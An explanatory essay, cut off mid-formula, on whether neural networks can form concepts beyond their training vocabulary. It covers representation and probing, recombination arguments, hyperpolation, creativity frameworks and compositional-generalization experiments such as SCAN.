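# Concept learning in neural networks: can they form concepts absent from their training vocabulary?

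## What a concept in a neural network is, and what "training vocabulary" can mean

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers using material that people supply, such as photographs with category names or large amounts of text. During training, the network forms internal patterns that correspond to properties of this material. Machine learning researchers and philosophers of mind disagree about how far such patterns can go beyond what people supplied. Some think the patterns only rearrange it, while others think a network can form concepts that nobody gave it in any form. Much of the dispute depends on the meanings of "concept" and "vocabulary", which writers use in different senses.

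### How a network computes and learns

A network consists of simple units in layers. The first layer holds the input as numbers, for instance the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each unit in the next layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed curve, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. In symbols:

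a = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is the constant, σ is the curve, and a is the result, called the unit's activation. Activations change with the input, but the weights stay fixed after training. Units between the first and last layers are called hidden units. Neither the input nor the desired output specifies what their activations should be.

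The weights start at random values. The network processes an example, and a formula called the loss, L, measures how far the output lies from the target. Calculus then gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step the other way:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. Training repeats this many times over many examples. The rule refers only to the error at the output, and leaves open what the hidden units come to respond to.

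In a language model, the target is usually the next piece of text. Most language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers, called activations, for each position in the text. Each layer adds its results to these numbers, and later layers read them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, describes this list as a shared communication channel. At any layer, the list for one position is a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases spread over many units.

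### Representations and features

In machine learning, "representation" often means any pattern of activity between input and output. Every hidden layer then represents something by definition, so saying that a network represents cats would tell us almost nothing. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) uses a stricter sense from philosophy, in which a representation is an internal component whose function is to encode something external and so drive appropriate behaviour. The paper also distinguishes the vehicle, the internal state that does the encoding, from the content, which is what that state encodes. For example, the vehicle could be a pattern of activations and its content the Golden Gate Bridge.

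The word "feature" is ambiguous in the same way. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single units, directions and the nodes of a circuit (a subnetwork behind some behaviour) among the things researchers call features. These are all vehicles. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses the word for a pattern in the input that a layer encodes. The second usage is clearer here. A feature is then a property of the input, and a direction is one way a network may encode it.

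Under the linear representation hypothesis, each concept c has its own direction, given by a vector e(c), and the network's state is roughly the sum of the vectors for the concepts that apply. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) writes this sum as Σ e(cᵢ). The state for "a red kite" would contain e(red) plus e(kite), and a researcher could measure how strongly red is present by projecting the state onto the red direction. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all concepts work this way, from a weak version, in which some do. The evidence favours the weak version, because researchers have found many usable directions but also features that lie on curved surfaces or spread over several interacting subspaces.

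### Carrying information is weaker than representing

A tree's rings carry information about its age because rings and age vary together in a lawful way. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) uses this example to distinguish natural information, which needs no mind or purpose, from representation. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) draws a similar contrast between a rock and a thermometer. Both convey information, but only the thermometer has the function of representing temperature.

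Information of this kind has an exact measure. The entropy H(X) is the average surprise in learning the value of X, and the mutual information between X and Y is the part of that surprise which Y removes:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

If half the sentences in a collection are English and half are French, the language of a randomly drawn sentence has one bit of entropy. If a network's activations determine the language, no entropy remains once the activations are known, and the mutual information between them is one bit. Mutual information is symmetrical, so the language carries as much information about the activations as they carry about the language. Representation is not symmetrical, because the language does not represent the activations even when they represent it.

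Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes four conditions that are jointly sufficient for an internal state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables behaviour towards the feature that holds up under small changes in circumstances, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman's example is a paper map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets and also about the ink in stock at the factory that printed it. A driver who navigates with the map uses only the information about the streets, so the map represents the streets and not the ink. If the driver could use the map only to soak up spilled milk, it would not represent the streets either.

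Philosophers disagree about whether the possibility of error belongs on the list. Jacqueline Harding requires that a representing state be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent. Yetman leaves this out, partly because an inaccurate representation can still lead to success. A map that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else works well for a driver who stays on the highways. For concepts, though, some room for error seems hard to avoid, because a state that groups cases together can put a case in the wrong group.

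### Probes and causal interventions

Researchers test whether a network's activations carry information about a property by training a probe, a small model that predicts the property from the activations. For example, to test whether the first hidden layer of a translation model carries information about the input's language, a researcher collects the layer's activations for many sentences, labels them "English" or "French", and trains the probe to predict the label. If the probe's error is low enough on sentences it wasn't trained on, the layer carries that information. Researchers keep probes simple because a powerful probe could compute something that the network never makes available to its later layers.

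A probe can be accurate without detecting the intended concept. Yetman discusses a case from the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who examined probes that separated true from false statements using the activations of LLaMA, a language model. The probes' accuracy ranged from 72.2 to 97.3 percent, but it dropped sharply on negated versions of the same statements, for some probes to below chance. The probes had probably detected some property that correlated with truth in the original statements.

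Even a probe that reads the right property shows only that the property can be read, and not that the network uses it. For that, researchers turn to causal intervention: they change the internal state and see whether behaviour changes as the proposed content predicts. If a state encodes parts of speech, deleting it should damage the network's grammar. If the network only becomes worse at telling dogs from horses, the proposal was wrong. A common method adds a direction v to the activations h at a chosen strength α:

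h′ = h + αv

Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal. Researchers average a language model's activations over requests it refuses, then subtract the average over matched requests it answers. Adding the resulting direction makes refusal more likely, and suppressing it makes refusal less likely. This is good evidence that the direction influences refusal, but it does not show that the direction is the only way the model encodes refusal, and changing it may affect several features at once. A null result is also hard to interpret, because networks often hold the same information in more than one place and deleting one copy may change nothing.

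### Rival definitions of a concept

Philosophers and cognitive scientists most often treat concepts as constituents of thoughts. In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy survey *Concepts*, Margolis and Laurence (2023) describe someone who believes that Dave is taller than Cathy and that Cathy is taller than Ben, and who concludes that Dave is taller than Ben. On this account, the inference works because the beliefs share parts, including CATHY and TALLER. A network with concepts in this sense would need an internal state that has the same content within many larger states, and later layers would have to combine it with others systematically.

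Other philosophers identify a concept with an ability. On this view, having the concept CAT means being able to tell cats from non-cats and draw some inferences about them, so we can judge whether a network has the concept from its behaviour alone. The two accounts can lead to opposite conclusions about the same machine. Margolis and Laurence cite Daniel Dennett's example of a chess computer. It may be sensible to say that the computer thinks it is good to bring the queen out early, even though its program contains no representation with that content.

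On a third family of views, concepts are abstract objects, the meanings that words express, and they exist whether or not anyone has grasped them. A network could then come to possess a concept but never create one. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke favours a view of this kind partly because it allows for concepts that human beings will never acquire. Defenders of the first account reply that they can allow for this too, since a type of mental representation may exist even if no mind yet contains an instance of it. On either view, there can be concepts that no person has had.

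Machine learning research adds two less demanding notions of a concept. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, count equivalence classes as concepts. An equivalence class is a set of cases that a system treats as the same. If r(x) is the network's internal response to input x, then x and y belong to the same class whenever r(x) = r(y). This definition is very easy to meet, because any function sorts its inputs into such classes, even a look-up table that stores every answer separately. A network therefore has countless classes, and most of them are of no interest.

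The other notion equates a concept with a direction in activation space. This notion is more demanding, at least under Barez and colleagues' definition of the internal structure behind a concept, which requires that its activation both predict the concept's presence and affect behaviour connected with the concept. But a direction is a vehicle that carries content, so calling it the concept confuses the vehicle with the content. The notion also fails for any concept that the network encodes in a curved or scattered form.

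For Barez and colleagues, a concept is a distinct unit of information that recurs across contexts, whether or not people can name it. If we also require that the network use this information, we get a workable standard: a concept is a reusable representation that groups cases together and guides behaviour across many contexts. This standard is stricter than an equivalence class but looser than what many philosophers require of a constituent of thought, since it does not require conscious deliberation or unlimited freedom to combine with other concepts.

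### Four meanings of "training vocabulary"

A concept is new only relative to some stock of earlier ones, and writers have at least four different stocks in mind.

The **label vocabulary** is the set of categories or targets in the training signal. A network trained to sort recipes into "sweet" and "savoury" does not have "spicy" in its label vocabulary, even if half the recipes contain chillies.

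The **text vocabulary** contains the words and ideas that occur in a language model's training text. If a model were trained only on cookbooks, its text vocabulary would include "spicy" but not football's offside rule. Removing a word does not always remove the idea, since recipes for mayonnaise would still describe an emulsion even if the word "emulsion" were deleted from every cookbook.

A learner's **primitive vocabulary** is what it can express before it learns anything. Suppose a program has only a detector for the word "sugar", a detector for the word "flour", and the operations "and" and "not". Before it has seen any recipes, it can express "sugar and not flour" but not "sugar before flour", because it doesn't detect word order. It is much harder to say what an untrained neural network can express in this sense.

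The **human vocabulary** contains the concepts for which people have words. Suppose a network groups together certain sauces that curdle under the same combination of heat, acid and stirring, and no cook has ever named or noticed the group. That group is outside the human vocabulary. Which concepts have words also depends on the language. Hewitt and colleagues mention the Dutch "gezelligheid", a sense of warmth and cosiness in company, for which English has no single word.

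These stocks overlap only partly. "Spicy" is missing from the recipe labels but appears in the cookbooks. The offside rule is missing from the cookbooks but familiar to millions of people. "Sugar and not flour" is missing from the labels, but the simple program could express it from the start, so whether learning it adds anything depends on what counts as recombination. Training data can also contain every case of a concept without containing the concept itself. For example, every recipe in the group of curdling sauces may appear in the training text, while no sentence there describes what the recipes have in common.

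A language model also has a "vocabulary" in a fifth, technical sense that is easily confused with the other four. Before training, engineers fix a list of tokens, the strings into which the model's software splits all text. An algorithm usually chooses them by frequency. Common words get their own tokens, rarer words are split into fragments, and single characters or bytes cover the rest. The token "ing" corresponds to no concept. The token "bank" covers both the financial institution and the side of a river, so the model has to use the surrounding words to tell the two meanings apart. "Gezelligheid" may have no token of its own, but the model can still read and write it in pieces. Each token's vector starts as random numbers, so the list gives the model spellings but no meanings. A model whose only tokens were the 256 possible bytes could spell every word in every language, although hardly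 any of those tokens would name a concept.

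## When a new concept is only a recombination of old ones

Whether networks "only recombine" old concepts depends on what "recombine" means, and the word has at least four senses. If spelling an idea out counted as recombination, every idea in Newton's *Principia* would be a recombination of the 256 possible bytes.

### Four senses, from loosest to strictest

In the loosest sense, a concept is a recombination if some procedure can compute it from the learner's inputs. Everything a trained network represents is a recombination in this sense, because the network's weights follow from its architecture, random starting values and training data, and its activations follow from the weights and the current input. The same is true of everything a person thinks, if the brain is a physical system working on genes, experience and chance. This definition therefore covers every physical learner and cannot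 distinguish networks from people.

Standard information theory runs into similar trouble. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of some data x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. Processing the data with a program f adds at most the length of f and a constant:

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) that this measure fits AlphaZero badly. The program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at games such as chess and Go by playing against itself, without learning from human games. The rules and the training algorithm are both short, so by this measure the trained network contains almost no information. But the measure ignores how much computation it takes to produce the network. For anyone with limited computing power, having the algorithm is very different from having the network it produces after thousands of hours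 of training.

Finzi and colleagues also trained a transformer on sequences of 512 symbols generated by a simple program. The program drew each sequence from a random table, which gave the chance that each of eight symbols would follow each of the others. The model received the table with some parts deleted, followed by the sequence. To predict well, it had to use the remaining parts and estimate the missing ones by tracking which symbols followed which. Its final loss matched the theoretical value for doing both. The program never estimates anything, so the model had acquired a procedure that the source of its data lacked, although that procedure is still computable from the data.

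In a narrower sense, a concept is a recombination if it can be defined in the supplied vocabulary, however long the definition. With n on/off features and the words "and", "or" and "not", we can define any grouping of the possible cases by listing its members, so this test excludes none of them. There are 2^(2ⁿ) such groupings, or 16 for two features and about 4.3 billion for five. The test excludes a concept only when the vocabulary lacks a necessary part, as with the program that detects "sugar" and "flour" but cannot express "sugar before flour". Even then, it may exclude too little. In *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2024) notes that someone could explain Darwin's theory of evolution using only words from the King James Bible, but he thinks, reasonably, that the theory still goes beyond the ideas in the Bible.

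We can tighten the requirement by asking for a short definition, but the length of a definition depends on the vocabulary. Listing the members of the concept "an odd number of these ten inputs are on" takes 512 entries, each specifying all ten inputs. If the vocabulary already includes "exactly one of two", nine uses of that phrase are enough. Switching between general-purpose programming languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, but for a small concept this constant can be far larger than the definition itself.

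A short definition can also be almost useless in practice. In Conway's Game of Life, a brief rule updates every cell of a grid according to its neighbours, and so determines everything that happens there. People who study the game still talk about gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, because following a glider takes much less work than updating every cell. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the outcome of 48 steps of three simpler, one-dimensional systems of this kind, whose rules are equally short. Under rule 15 the model soon predicted as well as possible and needed little structure, while under rule 30 the outcome stayed unpredictable. Under rule 54 the model improved slowly and absorbed a lot of structure into its weights. The experiment measured only the amount of structure, not whether the model represented anything like a glider.

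In the strictest sense, a recombination takes a single step, which compares a weighted sum of the supplied features with a threshold. One "and", "or" or "not" can be computed this way. For inputs of 0 or 1, "x₁ and x₂" is x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, and "x₁ or x₂" is x₁ + x₂ > 0.5.

### A worked example: exactly one of two

A single weighted sum cannot determine whether exactly one of a network's two inputs is on. The sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b would have to be positive when exactly one input is on, so w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0. It would also have to be zero or less when both are off, so b ≤ 0. Adding the first two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b > −b ≥ 0. The sum is then positive when both inputs are on, but it should be zero or less.

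Two hidden units solve the problem:

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) | h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) | output = h₁ − 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The unit h₁ counts the inputs that are on, and h₂ responds only when both are. *Breaking Through*, a university course text, describes such hidden units as a new coordinate system. In the original coordinates, the four input cases are the corners of a square, and the two "exactly one" cases are at opposite corners, so no straight line separates them from the rest. In the new coordinates, both cases land on the point (1, 0), and a straight line separates that point from the other two cases, at (0, 0) and (2, 1).

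Whether "exactly one" is a new concept for this network depends on what counts as recombination. It is not new in the loosest sense, because it can be computed from the inputs. It is also not new in either of the senses that ask for a definition, because it has a short one, "one or the other but not both". But that definition needs the word "not". Any concept built from "and" and "or" alone stays true when another input turns on, whereas "exactly one" becomes false, so it is new relative to a vocabulary without "not". It is also new if recombination means a single weighted sum.

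Yet each part of the network performs only a single step. The hidden units are thresholded sums of the inputs, and the output is a weighted sum of the hidden units. Together, the two steps produced something that no single step can. So even if each layer only adds up what it receives, the whole network can do more than add up what people supplied. Its output is still a combination of what they supplied in the broader sense that it is computed from it.

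### Heninger's argument about the span of ideas

Jeffrey Heninger, who has written for the research organisation AI Impacts, relies on an inference of this kind in *Increasing the Span of the Set of Ideas* (2024). He defines the span of the set of ideas as all the thoughts anyone has ever had and every recombination of those thoughts or their parts. The term is an analogy with the span of a set of vectors, which contains all their weighted sums. He claims that people can enlarge the span of ideas but neural networks cannot.

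Heninger's case that people can form concepts that aren't recombinations of old ones does not depend on any theory of the brain. At one time nothing had thoughts, so the first organism to have one had no existing concepts to recombine. Humans also think about far more than chimpanzees or amphibians do, and human thoughts don't look like rearrangements of our ancestors' thoughts. His most detailed example is Nicaraguan Sign Language. In 1977 Nicaragua opened a school for deaf children, and enrolment grew from 40 that year to 400 in 1983. The children typically had a few hundred gestures for use at home but no language. When an American linguist visited, she found that they had invented a language with verb conjugation and some very unusual grammar. Heninger argues that a few hundred children could not have found a grammar in under ten years by searching through possible gestures.

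The argument that networks cannot form new concepts starts from their structure. Each layer combines the outputs of the previous layer and passes the results through a simple function. The network's output depends only on the architecture, the training data, the current input and sometimes a random number generator. Heninger concludes that the output is always a recombination of these and so never leaves their span.

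If "recombination" means "computable from the ingredients", the conclusion is true, but it is also true of the children in Nicaragua. Their brains also had an architecture, shaped by evolution, and they also had experiences to learn from. Heninger replies that a brain is not a function, because its neurons can amplify tiny uncertainties and its connections run in loops, so the same input can produce different outputs. But a random number generator also makes a network's output vary, and Heninger already counts it among the network's ingredients. If "recombination" means something stricter, the conclusion does not follow from the premises, as the two-input network shows.

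The argument from the first thought also works against him, because whatever produced that thought worked with material that contained no thoughts. Ord describes how evolution produces new kinds of organism: mutations change the sequence of DNA, and the environment affects which of the results survive. This process produced brains even though every genome is an arrangement of the same four DNA bases.

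Heninger turns his view into six predictions. He would be surprised if, by 2050:

- a language model trained on a single language invented a new one;
- an image classifier trained to match words with images invented grammar;
- a model trained only on images without text invented writing;
- a model trained only on photographs and naturalistic art invented cubism;
- a system trained to fit classical theories of physics to data invented quantum mechanics;
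- a model trained to prove theorems in Euclidean geometry invented hyperbolic geometry.

All six predictions specify both the training material and the invention, so they are testable in principle. The physics prediction, for example, resembles experiments with language models trained only on old texts.

Chess is the hard case for Heninger because programs have found ideas there that people had missed. Strong programs advanced the h-pawn, at the edge of the board, in the middlegame more often than grandmasters did, and grandmasters later adopted the plan. Heninger responds by distinguishing the span of known strategies from the much larger span of chess moves. He thinks the programs found the plan by calculating sequences of moves, and so searched the larger span, whereas a network that relied only on positional judgement would only recombine the strategies in its training set. He admits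 that this may be untestable, since there may be no sharp line between calculation and positional judgement. The claim is even harder to apply to AlphaZero, because nobody gave it any games to take strategies from.

A reader's comment on the AI Impacts blog objects that this argument proves too much. We could describe the new Go openings that AlphaZero found as recombined moves, but we could equally describe all human creativity as recombined muscle contractions. Heninger anticipates part of the problem, which is that being limited to recombination is hardly a restriction if every invention is a search through some larger set. He answers that some sets are too large to search, and he suspects that the possible sounds and shapes from which someone might build a language are among them. This claim is more interesting, but it no longer follows from the way layers combine their inputs, because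 it concerns what a network can find in the time available, which depends on how well training guides the search.

### Interpolation, extrapolation and hyperpolation

Ord gives a more precise account of going beyond the data. Suppose we know the height of the ground at several points along a straight road. Estimating the height between two of them is interpolation, and estimating it along the road beyond the last one is extrapolation. Estimating the height of a field beside the road is what Ord calls hyperpolation, because the data do not vary in that direction.

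The general definitions use weighted sums of the known points, Σ αᵢxᵢ, with weights that add up to 1. Without negative weights, these sums fill the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every point. Allowing negative weights extends them to the affine hull, the smallest flat space through the points. Interpolation concerns new points in the convex hull, extrapolation those outside it but still in the affine hull, and hyperpolation those outside the affine hull.

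Hyperpolation looks hopeless at first, since any number of surfaces pass through the same curve. Ord's example of how it can succeed begins with measurements along a line that fit this equation:

f(x) = cos(√(x² + 400))

The number 400 looks arbitrary. If we replace it with y², the equation becomes cos(√(x² + y²)), which describes circular ripples around a centre. The original curve is a slice through these ripples at a distance of 20 from the centre. The ripple equation predicts a height of 1 at the centre, while a surface made by copying the curve sideways predicts cos(20), or about 0.41. Both surfaces fit every measurement, but the ripple is simpler, and Ord conjectures that it is the best answer, or one of very few equally good ones.

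The example also shows how a new concept can help a learner. The point x = 10, y = 30 lies off the line of measurements, so predicting its height is hyperpolation. It is about 31.6 units from the centre, the same distance as the point on the line where x is about 24.5. The new point's distance therefore falls among those of the measured points, and a learner that has formed the concept "distance from the centre" can copy the height from the matching point on the line.

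Heninger thinks most of Ord's examples leave out the hardest part of inventing a language, which is working out which dimension to add, because they supply that dimension in advance. Ord's example of software that turns a photograph into a short video supports this criticism. The software extends a still image into time, a dimension along which the image does not vary, but it learned to do so from many videos that people supplied.

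Even ordinary extrapolation has no unique answer. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) compares sin(x) with its degree-9 Taylor polynomial, which approximates it. Between −π and π, they differ by at most about 0.007, but at 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796. A learner cannot distinguish the two functions from slightly noisy data in the first interval, so its built-in tendencies determine how it extrapolates. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes the usual tendency of networks whose units turn negative numbers into zero. Such a network fits a curve with straight pieces, and the outermost piece continues forever. After training on x² between −3 and 3, it would continue in a straight line where the true curve bends upwards.

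*On the evolution of the concept of probability* (2026) draws a much broader conclusion, that a network contains no knowledge of anything outside its data. It cites the universal approximation theorem, which states that for any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region, and any error ε > 0, some network stays within ε of f throughout the region. The argument is that the theorem covers only that region, but the lack of a guarantee elsewhere doesn't show that every network fails there.

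Networks hardly ever interpolate in the geometric sense. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) counts a new case as interpolation only if it lies in the convex hull of the training data. For points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if the number of samples exceeds roughly 2^(d/2)/d, which is about 11 trillion for 100 dimensions.

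Real images behave similarly. The same researchers took a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network represents each image with 512 numbers. When they kept only 10 of these numbers, chosen at random, 90 percent of the test images fell inside the hull of a million training images. With 20 numbers the share was 26 percent, and with 30 it was 1 percent. Networks routinely classify images outside the hull correctly, so a correct classification there is not evidence of a new concept. Balestriero and colleagues call every case outside the hull extrapolation, so their category also includes what Ord calls hyperpolation.

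People who say that networks merely interpolate usually mean something looser. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) refers to the "envelope" of the training data and cites the manifold hypothesis, the idea that natural data lie on or near surfaces with far fewer dimensions than the space around them. Ord illustrates this with the positions of mobile phones, which have three coordinates but stay close to the Earth's surface. The straight line between a phone in London and one in Sydney runs deep underground, so any useful interpolation has to follow the surface. In this looser sense, much of what networks do may well be interpolation. But whether something counts as interpolation depends on the surface and coordinates we choose, and, as the ripple showed, a learner can form new coordinates.

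### Boden's three kinds of creativity

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden asks whether a new idea fits the existing rules of its field or changes them. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) describe her three kinds of creativity in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Exploratory creativity finds new ideas within a conceptual space, the system of rules that determines what is possible in a field. Transformational creativity changes the space itself, so people can think things they previously could not. Boden describes this change as altering, adding or deleting dimensions of the space, which is why Ord connects transformational creativity with hyperpolation.

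*Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) classifies move 37 by AlphaGo, an earlier Go program, as exploratory, and relativity and non-Euclidean geometry as transformational. These labels depend on where we draw the boundaries of the space. Move 37 was exploratory relative to the rules of Go, which it obeyed, but arguably transformational relative to the habits of expert players. Hyperbolic geometry can be defined briefly in Euclid's vocabulary by allowing more than one parallel to a line through a given point and keeping the other axioms, yet mathematicians took some two thousand years to accept it. A brief recombination of old concepts can therefore be very hard to reach, because nobody sees why it is worth considering.

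Franceschelli and Musolesi argue that agents built on language models achieve combinational and exploratory creativity but not transformational creativity. Their main reason is that these models sample from a probabilistic model of human language, and so stay within human limits. This reason is weak because a probability distribution over text also covers sentences that nobody has written, and Ord's example of Darwin and the Bible shows that old words can express a new idea.

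In 2024, general-purpose models had apparently produced no new results in mathematics or science, and Ord took this as a sign that they could not hyperpolate. Franceschelli and Musolesi report that OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 has since derived a new formula in theoretical physics by finding a pattern in simpler expressions. They classify this as extrapolation because the model generalised from a series of cases.

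Nobody has a good test for transformational creativity. In one common creativity test, test-takers list words whose meanings are as far apart as possible, but *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) notes that a model could score well by memorising such a list. Franceschelli and Musolesi consider a test closer to hyperpolation, in which the examples lie in a space of n dimensions and the answer requires n + 1. However, the test's designer has to choose the extra dimension, and so has already done the creative part. They call the testing problem "open, and potentially unsolvable", and expect us to recognise this creativity only when a system produces something like a new geometry or artistic style.

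In *Universe of Thoughts*, Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani (2025) try to make Boden's distinction testable. They divide the conditions on a solution into fixed requirements and changeable rules. Their exploratory procedure looks for new solutions under the existing rules, while their transformational procedure first replaces those rules with others. With GPT-4o, the transformational procedure scored best on two design tasks, controlling traffic on a one-lane bridge and reducing peak electricity demand. The comparison used only ten outputs per method on each task. The procedure also instructs the model to change the rules, so the scores measure how well a model can do this on request and provide little evidence about whether it would do so unprompted.

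### Three questions for any candidate concept

For a given network and concept, we can ask whether the concept was readable before training, whether someone can define it briefly in the supplied vocabulary, and whether the network uses it. These questions are easier to answer than whether the concept is new in an absolute sense.

To find out whether a concept was readable before training, researchers must limit the power of the decoder, the tool that reads the network's activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that a powerful enough decoder can match any network to any algorithm, under fairly weak assumptions. The paper also shows this in practice with language models whose weights were still random. The task was to identify who receives something in a sentence. For example, if Mary and John went to a shop and John then gave away a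 drink, the answer is Mary. The decoder matched the untrained networks to an algorithm for this task with 100 percent accuracy, although the networks could not do the task, so the match came from the decoder. A fairer test applies the same simple probe to the same architecture before and after training. If the probe succeeds only afterwards, training has at least made the concept easier to read.

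For on/off features, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) measures the length of a definition by its degree, the largest number of features it must multiply together. "Exactly one" equals x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, so its degree is 2. In the worked example, h₂ equals x₁x₂ in all four cases, so the hidden unit supplied the missing product. The paper tested the measure on two small language models, using sentences that stated whether A, B and C were true. From probes for these three facts, it recovered degree 2 for "exactly one of A and B" and degree 3 for "an odd number of A, B and C", as the theory predicts. A concept such as "sugar before flour" would need a different measure, because its definition depends on order.

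A readable concept with no short definition may still be an accident of the network's geometry. *Compressed Computation* (2025) studies a small network trained to compute "and" for pairs of features, and finds that "exactly one" is also readable from its units, although reading it requires much larger weights than reading a single feature. A probe trained to detect x₁ using only cases where x₂ is off may detect "exactly one" instead, because the two agree in all those cases. It would then be wrong whenever x₂ is on. Causal interventions, which address the third question, also require a limit on the decoder, because Sutter and colleagues matched interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm.

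The three questions can have different answers even in the two-input network. A linear probe cannot read "exactly one" from the inputs, its definition is short, and the network uses it only if some later layer reads the output. "Both", which h₂ detects, can be read from a single sum of the inputs, so the hidden layer did not have to make it readable. The network still uses it, since setting h₂ to zero changes the output from 0 to 2 when both inputs are on.

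## How well networks combine the concepts they have

Compositional generalization is the ability to handle new combinations of parts that each appeared in training. Suppose a network is trained on red squares, blue squares and blue circles, and then has to describe a red circle. It has the representations it needs if it learned colour and shape separately, but not if it learned "red square" as a single pattern.

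Success with the red circle would not show that the network had formed a new basic concept, because the training images already contained redness and circles. Failure might mean that the network never learned RED as a reusable concept, and a network that misses the concepts in its own data is unlikely to form others. Or the network might represent color and shape separately but be unable to combine them. Recent experiments have found evidence of both problems.

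### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks are poor models of the mind because they don't explain the systematicity of thought, meaning that the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think related ones. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary, for example, can also think that Mary loves John. This is easy to explain if thoughts consist of parts arranged by rules, since both thoughts use the same parts and the same rule. A network that only associates inputs with outputs could learn to handle "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John".

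Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that someone could build a system of symbols and rules out of network units. They said the symbols and rules would then explain the systematicity, and the network would only implement them. Researchers can test the harder question of whether an ordinary network becomes systematic through training, without built-in symbols.

### The SCAN test

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a test in which a network reads a command in simplified English and must produce the matching actions. For "jump opposite left and walk thrice", it must turn left twice, jump, and walk three times. A grammar with 13 words and 6 actions generates 20,910 commands, each with one correct output. They tested 180 versions of the recurrent networks then in common use, which read a command one word at a time.

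They first held out a random fifth of the commands, and the best network got 99.8 percent of these right. A network trained on only 2 percent of the commands scored about 54 percent on new ones, and one trained on 4 percent scored about 93 percent. However, even the 2 percent sample contained every phrase that the test commands joined with "and" or "after", on average eight times each, so the network mostly had to connect familiar phrases.

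Next, they trained networks on commands that need up to 22 actions and tested them on commands that need 24 to 48. The best average score was 20.8 percent. The networks failed partly because they ended their answers at the wrong point, since the score rose to 60.2 percent when the researchers supplied the correct length.

The last test came closest to Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. In training, "jump" appeared only on its own, while the other verbs appeared in every kind of command, such as "walk twice". The networks then had to carry out commands such as "jump twice", and they performed very poorly, according to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019).

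It is debatable how much this failure proves. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) attributes it to real regularities in the training data. "Jump" never appeared beside another word, so a network that learned to treat it as a standalone word had fitted the data. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) also argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalization. People who learn a new verb already know from a lifetime of language that verbs combine with "twice", whereas these networks started from random weights and were trained on only a handful of verbs.

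A follow-up by the same researchers and João Loula tested networks on new arrangements of familiar words, such as "jump around right" when the networks had already been trained on "jump", "around" and "right". *Compositionality decomposed* reports that the researchers found considerably more evidence of systematic generalization but still concluded that the networks did not learn compositionally. Convolutional networks later did better on SCAN than recurrent ones, but their errors followed no pattern, which suggests that they had not fully mastered any of the rules.

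### Practice at combining

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) answered the challenge by changing the training and keeping a generic network. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality, trains the network on many short episodes, each of which introduces a new word that the network has to use in combinations. For example, it might learn "jump" and then have to interpret "jump around right twice". Memorising one word's meaning helps little in the next episode, so the network improves mainly by getting better at combining words.

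Lake and Baroni gave people and the network the same tasks, which used nonsense words such as "dax" and "zup". The network did as well as people and sometimes better, according to the Association of American Universities' account of the study, *Can AI Grasp Related Concepts After Learning Only One?* Both did better than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model.

This is good evidence that the design of ordinary networks does not rule out human-like systematicity. It does not show that ordinary training produces it, since the network was trained on exactly the skill that the test measured. A defender of Fodor and Pylyshyn could say that systematicity here depends on well-chosen training, while in people it comes from the structure of thought. But children also hear thousands of new words used in combination, so practice may explain part of human systematicity too.

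### Scale, variety and rare parts

Special practice may be unnecessary if a network is large enough and sees enough data. To test this, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, built families of tasks from a stock of M modules, each of which is a grid of numbers, Θ. A task selects up to K modules, gives each a strength z, adds them up, and uses the total as the weights of a small network:

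f(x) = Ω · max(0, (z₁Θ₁ + z₂Θ₂ + …)x)

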